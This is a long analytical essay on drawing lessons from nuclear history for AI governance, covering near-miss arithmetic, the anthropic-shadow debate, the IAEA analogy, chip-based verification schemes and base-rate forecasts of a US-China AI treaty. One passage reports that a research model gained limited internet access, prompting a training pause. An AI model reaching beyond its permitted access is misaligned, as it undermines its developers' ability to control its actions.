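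Suppose the four mechanisms fail independently in a crash. Exactly three will fail in 0.4% of crashes under a good design, where each has a 10% chance of failing, and in 25% under a weak design, where each has a 50% chance. Goldsboro alone favours the weak design by about 70 to 1. But if there were 30 such crashes and we remember only the worst, even the good design had a 10% chance of producing a near miss like this one, while the weak design had an 86% chance of producing a nuclear explosion. So Goldsboro is fairly reassuring if it was the worst of 30 crashes, though it would be alarming as a single accident.

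Similar arithmetic limits what the list of incidents can prove. If each of 60 incidents had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of escaping all of them would be only 0.2%, so most of them cannot have been that close to war. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of escaping them all would be 55%. A couple could still have been very close, since two incidents that each had a one-in-three chance of leading to war would both end without one 44% of the time.

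The engineer Martin Hellman used history differently, by splitting the path to war into steps. Baum and colleagues report that he put the chance of an event that could start a Cuba-like crisis at 6% a year, and the chance that such an event becomes a crisis at a third. He had no historical record of how often such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often that leads to full-scale war, so he guessed 10 to 50% for each. Multiplying the four probabilities gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year for this one route to war. The 25-fold spread comes entirely from the two guesses, and better evidence about close calls could help narrow it.

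### Histories that nobody could observe

Some people think even the 3.6% limit is too optimistic, because if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years without one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom developed this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

Suppose 1,000 planets like ours each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and their people have only a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only those 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of surviving falls towards zero, so does the share of observers who find a past disaster. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence"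 in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe us out.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this gets the inference the wrong way round. The 5.5 tells us what record to expect if we already know the chance, but we know the record and want to find the chance. For someone who looks back over *n* periods with *k* eruptions, none of them fatal, the probability of that record is proportional to

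pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ,

where *p* is the chance of an eruption in each period and *q* the chance of surviving one. The last factor does not contain *p*, so it can't favour one value of *p* over another. The best estimate is therefore the observed frequency, *k*/*n*, just as it is for a coin. Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters has the same structure.

Thomas thinks the argument for the anthropic shadow overlooks that survival is itself evidence of lower risk. Suppose 1,000 planets have a 0.1% yearly chance of a war that kills everyone, and another 1,000 have a 3.6% chance. After 81 years, people are left on about 922 of the safer planets and 51 of the more dangerous ones. None of the inhabited planets has had such a war, but about 95% of them are the safer kind.

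This count assumes that we are equally likely to be on any inhabited planet. Someone who thinks our existence was certain, and therefore not evidence either way, could still consider the two kinds of planet equally likely. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about when our confidence should match known chances if those chances affect how many observers exist. His argument still seems stronger, because a Martian watching the Earth would clearly count our survival as evidence of low risk, and we have the same facts about the Earth as the Martian.

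Baum and colleagues mention the shadow as one reason history may understate the risk of nuclear war. But it matters much less for nuclear war than for vast eruptions, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. In 1955, for example, the Soviet Union had only about 200 nuclear weapons. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a war, Ćirković and colleagues' formula would raise an estimated 9% chance of war only to about 10%.

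The dispute therefore matters mainly for claims about extinction. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, we can't infer from the absence of an extinction-level war how likely one was, and the case for nuclear governance has to rest on how its safeguards work. If Thomas is right, the years without such a war count fully as evidence, but they are still consistent with a yearly chance of 3.6%.

### Judge the range of outcomes

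An analyst should judge a governance arrangement by all the outcomes it could have produced, weighted by how likely each was, as well as by the actual outcome. For nuclear weapons, that means asking what would have happened if a particular officer had been less calm or a particular switch had failed.

Suppose that in 1983 each of the three layers above Petrov had a 10% chance of believing a false alarm. If they judged independently, about one false alarm in 1,000 would reach the top as genuine. If they all relied on the same data and made the same mistake, it could be one in ten. Under the Soviet policy that Podvig describes, such a mistake would lead to a preliminary command. Under a policy of launching on warning, which he says the United States has, it could start a nuclear war. Under any of these arrangements, the false alarm would be dismissed at least nine times out of ten, so the good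 outcome in 1983 gives no reason to copy one rather than another.

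## Check whether the lesson carries over to AI

Even with good evidence that international inspections helped keep most countries from building nuclear weapons, we would still need a reason to expect inspections to work on AI. Many people look for one in how similar the two technologies are. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share, including military uses and arms races, and ten that only AI has, including falling costs and a leading role for private companies. They judge the differences more important, and they may be right, but the list can't show it because the tally depends on how the features are divided. The paper lists military applications and a revolution in warfare as separate similarities, for instance, and merging them would leave nine similarities against ten differences.

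### Why counting similarities proves little

Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) distinguishes the similarities between two things from the causal links within each. A shared feature supports a conclusion about the less familiar case only if it has the right causal link to the result in the familiar one. Sound echoes and light reflects, and sounds differ in pitch as light differs in colour. Many nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light must also travel through some substance, as sound does. They were wrong, because echoes and pitch come from wave motion, and not every wave needs a substance to move through.

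Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turns this into two tests. Someone who argues by analogy must first explain how the shared features produce the result in the familiar case, and then check that no known difference would break that link in the new one. Differences that don't affect the link need not defeat the argument, however many there are.

Mill Street's crashes fell from six a year to two after the council put in a speed bump. Suppose speeding had caused five of the six, and the bump prevented 80% of those. Another street may have the same width, shops and number of crashes, but if speeding causes only one of its six crashes a year and a blind junction causes the rest, the same bump would prevent 0.8 crashes a year. A country lane that looks nothing like Mill Street would benefit more than the second street if speeding caused more crashes there.

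Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), call the conditions that a cause needs its support factors. In a simplified version of their equation,

outcome = b × policy + everything else,

where *b* is the size of the policy's effect and depends on the support factors. On Mill Street *b* was four crashes a year, and at the blind junction it would be 0.8. A study measures *b* only for the place where it was done. In the late 1980s an experiment in Tennessee raised test scores by cutting classes of 22 to 25 pupils to between 13 and 17. California introduced smaller classes across the state in 1996, but it was short of trained teachers and spare classrooms, and the gains were disappointing.

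Cartwright and Hardie add that a cause may carry over only under a more general description. The rule "account for the uranium" doesn't apply to AI, but "count something that the forbidden activity requires" might, if computer chips fit that description.

### What nuclear inspections need

People still propose an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028, beginning with talks between the United States and China. In November, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommended the IAEA's combination of rigorous inspections and technical help, and described both as part of nuclear safety.

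That description mixes up two of the IAEA's jobs. Its inspectors check that governments have not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. On reactor safety, the agency publishes standards and organises reviews by foreign experts, but national regulators decide whether a plant may run. An AI agency modelled on the inspectors could check, for example, whether a country had trained a model it had promised not to train. For the worry that a permitted model will behave dangerously, the closer comparison is the IAEA's safety work, where its powers are much weaker.

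The inspections have at least five support factors, and AI has each of them only in part.

| Support factor | Nuclear inspections | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce, detectable material | Enriched uranium and plutonium, which leave measurable traces | Advanced chips are scarce, but models are files that anyone can copy |
| Few facilities | About 1,300 sites worldwide | Few sites can train the largest models, but many can run a finished one |
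| State control | Governments own or license the plants | Private firms build the leading models |
| Interest shared by the superpowers | Both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries | Washington and Beijing are talking but have agreed no limits on development |
| Limited civilian spillover | Nuclear plants stand apart from most of the economy | Companies use AI in almost every industry |

The largest gap between nuclear technology and AI is in the material to be inspected. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. They can also swab surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal enrichment. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and a thief can copy them without removing the originals. *From Disclosure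 to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no equivalent for AI capabilities, and warns that an agency which ignored the problem would copy the "institutional form without its epistemic foundation", meaning the IAEA's structure without its means of verification.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. According to AI Frontiers, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates their design. In that respect, chips are easier to control than uranium, which many countries mine. But smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own.

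The number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability also falls as methods improve, while the uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds a year, a model that took 10,000 chips three months to train would need only about 370 chips for three months of training three years later. A rule written for the larger cluster would not cover it.

Inspecting training sites also does nothing about models that are already public. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. Anyone may download them, and their developers cannot recall them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, open models also weaken the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Klein and Patrick examined as a model for AI. Countries without the bomb accepted inspections partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. A government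 that can download a capable model for free has less to gain from a similar deal, though it might accept inspections in return for advanced chips.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspecting AI than critics suggest. Klyman and Piliero point out that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two, but IAEA inspectors also visit privately owned nuclear plants. A government must, however, be able to make its companies admit the inspectors. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The White House accord of September would not help much with domestic enforcement, since it does not legally compel the companies.

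People misdescribe the superpowers' shared interest more often than any other factor. Washington and Moscow agreed that *other* countries should not have the bomb, and the IAEA has never policed their arsenals. The two superpowers checked each other, with satellites and later with their own inspectors. The IAEA's board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China each have a veto there. The agency is therefore a reasonable precedent for Ferguson's idea of stopping the spread of models as capable as Mythos, but a poor one for restraining the United States and China, which lead the AI race.

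Some Americans reject any such restraint. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that both countries are investing so heavily because AI could greatly amplify a state's power. Nuclear weapons also amplified state power, yet the superpowers limited them. But they adopted most of those limits after each could destroy the other, and nobody knows whether AI will produce a similar stalemate.

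### Baker's case for inspecting chips

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes the most detailed argument that governments could create the missing conditions. He considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. Manufacturers would build in mechanisms that help inspectors check how the chips have been used, such as a log that shows signs of tampering. Inspectors would then confirm that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had altered them.

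For each likely objection to this scheme, Baker looks for a nuclear inspection system that overcame a similar one. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their missiles. Companies may fear that inspectors will steal secrets, but under New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, a soft cover hid the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be similar to or lower than the cost states accept for nuclear inspections.

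He attaches two conditions. Engineers must first develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without revealing secrets. Governments should also set up a limited system early, with powers they can extend when the political will arises. The IAEA's inspections grew this way. They began with research reactors, expanded by the end of the 1960s to all the nuclear plants a country declared, and included searches for secret plants only from the 1990s.

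That last step came after inspectors failed to find a secret weapons programme that Iraq was running in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. The outside world learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Experts whom Baker cites suggest, mostly without giving evidence, that the negotiators of the earlier rules expected intelligence agencies to report secret plants and thought most countries could not make bomb material without help. An AI treaty that relies on satellites to spot every large data centre would repeat the first assumption.

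Baker reports that the strongest version of each type of nuclear inspection system has no known major failures. But each has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Three catches in three attempts would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and Baker accepts that the public would not know about well-kept government secrets. The best result is that a worldwide network of sensors detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but North Korea announced them and had no wish to hide them.

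Baker's reasoning also has a gap. It treats a difficulty as manageable if *some* nuclear system faced one at least as hard, came into use and succeeded, but the examples come from different systems with different members. The superpowers accepted great secrecy risks to limit each other's missiles, and nearly two hundred states accepted the cost and nuisance of inspections in civilian plants. An AI treaty might have to overcome the hardest version of each problem at once, and no nuclear precedent shows that states can.

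### How much checking is possible now

Baker returned to the subject with other researchers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and described six ways to check rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months:

| Method | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | Other countries may not trust the supplier |
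| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Estimate the total computation and see whether declared work accounts for it | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
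| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Search for secret sites and activity | Other countries may not believe the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. For now, a determined government could probably evade the first three, and the last three need relatively little preparation.

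Using several methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the last three has a 40% chance of exposing a violation. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But a government that picks a small, loyal team defeats both whistleblowing and interviews, and makes spying harder. If all three succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 40%.

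The researchers also distinguish checking whether a rule is followed from choosing a useful rule. Inspectors might prove that nobody trained a model above a certain size, but that wouldn't show that smaller models are safe.

The pace of AI progress makes all this harder. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, writing for RWTH Aachen, notes that building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the Second World War. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Haydn Belfield expects comparable AI institutions to need "years or decades", while many tests that were hard for AI models in 2025 are now largely solved.

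In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the speed of research matters even after a treaty is in force. With the invented values used earlier, once a secret programme's chance of success exceeds 22% per period, cheating is worthwhile even for a cheater who is certain to be caught unless the programme succeeds first. Faster research raises that chance, so inspections that would deter cheating on a slow technology may not deter it on a fast one.

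### Where AI falls on Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions

Vaynman and Volpe, who scored 24 weapons technologies, ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. They conclude that AI is hard to control on both counts. Any sign of a system's military purpose will probably be hidden in its code. Because AI will be part of so many weapons and products, an inspector who studied one system could learn about many others. They expect these problems to defeat international controls on military AI even when governments understand the technology better.

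Nuclear technology is also hard to classify as military or civilian, but its uses are narrow. According to AI Frontiers, nuclear power makes up less than a tenth of the world's energy. When West German officials discussed inspections with the Americans in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but mentioned no wider threat to their security.

A rule about chips would be easier for inspectors to check. They would need to know only whether somebody had used more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model, not whether the model was military. A centre with tens of thousands of chips is a large building with a large power supply. SALT I used a similar shortcut, limiting launchers instead of missiles. If inspectors visited only the few largest centres, AI might leave the dead zone and become like nuclear technology, for which limits are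 difficult but possible.

A rule that ignores the purpose of training also restricts medical researchers and software companies, so more people have reason to oppose it. The largest centres may serve ordinary customers too, and inspectors could still learn a lot there. Vaynman and Volpe's dataset offers little guidance on how often states accept such rules, because it leaves out chips and other components. Its evidence that narrow use makes agreement easier was also weak.

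Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments should limit behaviour when they cannot limit capabilities. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but restricted dangerous manoeuvres and gave notice of some of them. They would adapt the notice requirement to cover AI incidents and large training runs. Such rules need less inspection than limits on capabilities, but the other side can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

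### The critics of 2026

Several critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the nuclear comparison misleads governments. Gibbons notes that a president's launch order could kill millions directly, whereas a company head who releases a model causes harm only later, when other people misuse it. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, which finds "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general and potentially transformative capability.

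This objection is serious by Bartha's test, because inspections depend on there being a site to inspect. A country that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium or extract plutonium somewhere, and inspectors can look for the place. After a company publishes a model's weights, people who misuse it may need no special site. The objection is strongest against plans to control models that already exist, and much weaker against a limit on training new ones, because the developer still needs a large number of chips.

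*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the test-ban talks of 1963, which Daley thinks anyone designing limits on advanced AI should study. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley writes that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Both sides moved their testing underground, and most American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. A limit on the largest AI training runs could likewise push developers towards smaller runs, or towards improving models after training.

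Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. He expects solutions to one problem to make another worse. He first warns of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, in which detailed records would reveal secrets and vague ones would leave doubt. Better AI tools would help inspectors find cheating, but would also help them infer things they were not supposed to learn. Opponents at home could then use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

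Baker hopes that chips can prove how someone used them without revealing the model or data, which would let states reassure each other while exposing less. Nobody has yet shown that such chips would withstand a determined government. Even if engineers succeed, the test ban suggests that solving the technical problem may not be enough. States later built a network of about 300 sensor stations that largely solved the detection problem of 1963, and they signed a complete ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force because some of the required states have not ratified it.

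Daley also says that he is comparing methods of verification, not strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability. If a country expects a lead in AI to become permanent, it has little reason to warn its rival, and no inspection method can give it one.

Defenders of the nuclear analogy, such as Hatz, reply that known differences are also instructive. AI computation leaves no radioactive trace, which is a reason to build logs into chips, and a published model cannot be withdrawn, which is a reason to check models before release. But some supposed differences are doubtful. Röhrlich points out that governments negotiated the lines between peaceful and military nuclear use, which Klyman and Piliero describe as hard, so the need to pick an arbitrary limit on computation does not set AI apart.

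### What AI's own record adds

Drawing lessons from events in AI governance avoids generalizing from one technology to another, but it still requires generalizing from one company or kind of AI to others. OpenAI provides the most direct evidence on whether a leading developer can stop. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that its strongest models now train without a live internet connection, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

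These pauses show that a company will sometimes interrupt its most advanced work during a race. They also suggest that restraint doesn't require a disaster, since the September pause followed an incident that had done no public harm on the scale of Chernobyl or thalidomide. At least one company says it can stop work on command, as a future treaty might require.

We can learn much less from OpenAI's two pauses about a pause across the industry. The September pause lasted 11 days and was a small sacrifice for OpenAI compared with the biologists' pause, which lasted about seven months and covered laboratories in many countries. Both decisions came from the same company about a month apart, so they are closer to one case than two. OpenAI could also end each pause when it chose, and it was the main source of information about what had stopped. An agreement between rivals would need outsiders who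 could check that each company had stopped.

In the other event, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after discussing the subject for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two more years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

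The decision shows that military rivals will begin drafting rules for one use of AI. It has not yet produced an adopted rule, the easiest measure of success, and it concerns weapons that act without a human operator, not the training of general models. It will, however, allow a test of Vaynman and Volpe's theory. If the United States, China and Russia all accept a binding limit on which autonomous weapons they may possess, with a way to detect violations, they will have made the kind of agreement that the theory predicts is out of reach. A text that only restricts how armies use such weapons would fit Vaynman and Volpe's advice to limit behaviour.

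## Turn several cases into a forecast

The nuclear precedent may carry over to AI only in part. To estimate how likely the United States and China are to agree on an AI limit that each can check, a good forecaster starts with the base rate, which is how often rivals in a similar position have reached such an agreement, and then adjusts it for what is unusual about AI.

People rarely start by looking at similar cases. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped to design a school course on decision-making in Israel. He asked each member of the team how long they would need to produce a proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. The man said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than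 seven years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate but had not used it. Kahneman's team took eight years.

### Two base rates for an AI treaty

The question needs exact terms: *by the end of 2036, will the United States and China have in force a binding agreement that caps some feature of AI development, or of the chips it needs, and that provides for checking compliance?*

Nothing the United States and China have signed so far would count. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes their new AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and see what the other is doing. Neither measure includes verification or enforcement. The Shenzhen agreement covers how armies use AI and does not limit what anyone may build.

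One possible population is the nuclear rivalry between Washington and Moscow, since AI is now near the centre of a great-power rivalry as nuclear weapons were then. The rivalry can be divided into overlapping ten-year periods, one starting each year from 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, to 2016. A period counts as a success if a new nuclear limit with provisions for checking compliance came into force during it. Such limits came into force in 1972, 1988, 1990, 1994 and 2011, so 36 of the 68 periods, or 53%, are successes.

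Another population is the weapons technologies that the United States and its main rival have both built since 1945. A technology counts as a success if a limit with provisions for checking compliance was in force within ten years of both countries starting to build it. A reasonable list has ten technologies: nuclear warheads, nerve gas, germ weapons, long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles, missile defences, missiles with several warheads, anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and armed drones. Only missile defences meet the criterion, because of a 1972 treaty, so the base rate is 10%. The limit on long-range missiles came about three years too late to count.

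Both populations are defensible. The rivalry resembles the present one in its stakes, while the list of technologies includes the weapons that nobody managed to limit. Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for all other weapons since the Second World War. Choosing nuclear weapons as the comparison therefore largely determines the forecast. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear precedents, partly because they offer the longest record of rival superpowers "successfully developing verifiable, trust-building mechanisms". That is a good reason to study how the mechanisms worked, but choosing cases for a forecast on that basis would be selecting on the outcome.

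Switching populations changes the rate by 43 percentage points, more than any single case does. Removing the 1972 agreements lowers the rivalry's rate from 53% to 38%, and counting the cruise missiles banned by the 1987 treaty as a separate technology raises the other population's rate from 10% to 18%. So when two people's forecasts differ, their choice of population may explain more of the gap than their views on whether the 1972 agreements succeeded.

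### Adjusting for what is special about AI

The next step is to convert each base rate to odds and multiply by a likelihood ratio for each unusual feature of the AI case. Each ratio should adjust only for what the base rate's population doesn't already reflect, so the same feature can need a different ratio for each population. The ratios below are illustrative guesses.

| | Nuclear rivalry | Weapons technologies |
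|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 53% | 10% |
| No earlier limit to build on | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hard to inspect and easy to copy | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Dialogue and incident channel | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| President Trump's opposition to global rules | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both governments fear losing control of the technology | 1.5 | 2 |
| **All ratios multiplied** | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| **Forecast** | 33% | 16% |

Many of the nuclear periods began after 1972, when negotiators had an earlier treaty to copy. Every technology on the other list started without one, so that list needs no correction for this. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control is harder to maintain when more actors can get the technology. This counts against an AI treaty, but less so in the second column, because germ and cyber weapons have the same problem.

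On 19 November Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The likelihood ratio for this evidence is close to 1 because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and presidents change their minds. Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II and later signed the 1987 INF Treaty.

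The dialogue is also weak evidence. Lonergan writes that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the September summit included a similar statement about AI in general. Rivals can repeat such statements for years without limiting anything.

The adjusted forecasts are closer together than the base rates, as one would expect if the ratios correct for real differences. Their average is about 24%. But the ratios are uncertain too, and halving or doubling each product widens the range to between 9% and 49%. A fair forecast would be about one in four, with anything between one in ten and one in two also reasonable. Even that wide range contradicts both the claim that a treaty is hopeless and the claim that it is the natural next step after the Cold War precedents.

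### How well experts forecast from analogies

Green and Armstrong tested whether experts predict better when they have to use analogies systematically. They described eight real conflicts, disguising the details of past ones where necessary, and gave three to six possible outcomes for each. In one conflict, artists occupied a gallery to demand government support. In another, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam.

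Some experts simply picked an outcome. Others first listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted the similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers always used the outcome of the highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
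| Experts who listed analogies (all) | 46% |
| Those with only one analogy | 38% |
| Those with two or more | 56% |
| Those with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The experts who listed analogies also made their own predictions, and 42% of these were correct. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted their own analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Neither working with colleagues nor having more years as a conflict specialist improved accuracy.

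*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), a related paper by the same researchers, found that experts without a method did little better than novices. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that forecasts made with high confidence were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for those made with low confidence.

The gain from having several analogies may be smaller than it looks. Experts were not randomly assigned to think of one analogy or two, so those who recalled several similar conflicts may just know more. The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Pooling all 210 analogies from the experts, in four ways, gave only 39 to 40%, less than the simple rule. The safest conclusion is that writing analogies down and following them works better than trusting instinct, at least in conflicts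 like these. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) later found a smaller average improvement of 8.4% for events such as conflicts and epidemics.

### Base rates in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide larger samples. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers answered hundreds of questions from American intelligence agencies, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training in probability, including how to find a comparison class (a population of similar events). The training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. Of the ten principles in the later version of the course, using comparison classes was most strongly linked to accuracy.

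The evidence for that link relied on forecasters ticking a box to say which principle they had used. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) instead used a program trained to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. Forecasters who used comparison classes more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18 in one set of tournament data and 0.32 in another. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in accuracy. Careful people may also be more likely to use base rates, and their care may improve their forecasts in other ways.

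These results support starting from a base rate but give little help in choosing one for an AI treaty. Tournament questions typically closed within a year, and many concerned events with a long record, such as missile launches or prices. Karvetski and colleagues warn that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude comparison class that lumps unlike cases together. For a rare event ten years away, nobody can quickly check whether the comparison class was too crude.

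### The analogies behind the Vietnam War

Leaders making urgent decisions seldom list several analogies and score them. The best-known study of how they use precedents is about the American decision to send large ground forces to Vietnam in 1965. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, compared the precedents that Lyndon Johnson and his advisers discussed, mainly these three:

| Precedent | What it suggested about Vietnam | Reception |
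|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler | Giving way would bring a bigger war | Widely accepted as showing the stakes |
| Korea, 1950–53, when American troops saved the south | Intervention could work, if it did not provoke China | The most influential |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954, when Vietnamese communists defeated France | A Western army could lose there | Rejected by most advisers |

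George Ball, the under secretary of state, pressed the comparison with France's earlier war in Vietnam. He also listed ways in which Vietnam differed from Korea, where the United Nations had backed the Americans, the southern government was more stable, and the enemy had openly invaded. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that France had been fighting a colonial war with a divided public at home. Ball's warning proved more accurate, although an accurate forecast can still rest on poor reasoning.

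Khong explains the choice with cognitive psychology. People reach for precedents that come to mind easily and look similar on the surface, and Korea was recent, Asian and divided into a communist north and an anti-communist south. People then tend to discount evidence that does not fit the precedent. Surface similarity may not influence everyone equally. Kretz and Krawczyk (2014), in *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting*, recorded economists in discussion and found that they seldom based analogies on it. But the economists were discussing their own subject, not making decisions about a war.

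The historian Ernest May argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American officials usually use the first precedent that occurs to them without asking how it might mislead. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that events people lived through, especially early in their careers, or that shook their whole country, shape their views out of proportion to how typical those events were. He added that people remember whether a policy succeeded better than they remember why. Vietnam fits his account well. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who firmly believed in the Korean comparison, had handled Asian affairs at the State Department during the Korean War, while Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s.

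The same mistake occurs in less prominent decisions. Green and Armstrong describe how American regulators approved an oil refinery in Maine by comparing the site with only one other port, Milford Haven in Wales. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

### Do analogies guide decisions or decorate them?

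Sceptics object that politicians decide first and then look for a precedent to justify the decision. If so, correcting the analogy would change how they defend the policy but not the policy itself. Johnson had reasons to fight in Vietnam besides historical analogies, including the fear that losing another country to communism would wreck his domestic programme.

Khong replies that analogies shape decisions by helping leaders define the situation, judge the stakes, and estimate which options will succeed and which are dangerous. He points out that the officials used them in private meetings and memos as well as in public. More importantly, he argues that the Korean analogy explains which option Johnson chose. A general wish to contain communism would fit several policies, including much heavier bombing. The Korean precedent favoured ground troops, used with enough restraint to keep China out,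 because China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced towards its border.

The private papers are weaker evidence than they seem, since officials also have to persuade one another in private. The argument about options is stronger, because a precedent cited only for rhetorical effect would not need to match the details of the policy. Even so, officials had reason to fear China without any analogy, and that fear would have favoured the same restraint. Khong makes a good case that analogies influenced the decision, but he can't show that Johnson would have stayed out of Vietnam without them.

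Today's leaders take their AI precedents largely from the Cold War, though fewer and fewer of them took part in it. Jeffrey Record, a defence scholar, has examined the risk that American leaders will base decisions on the Cold War while knowing little about it.

### A procedure for an analyst

The following steps would have helped Johnson's advisers, and they apply equally to a forecast about AI.

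1. **Write down the lesson and the population before counting anything.** If two populations seem equally fair, keep both and report both results, as in the forecast above. Dropping one after seeing the numbers brings back selection on the outcome.
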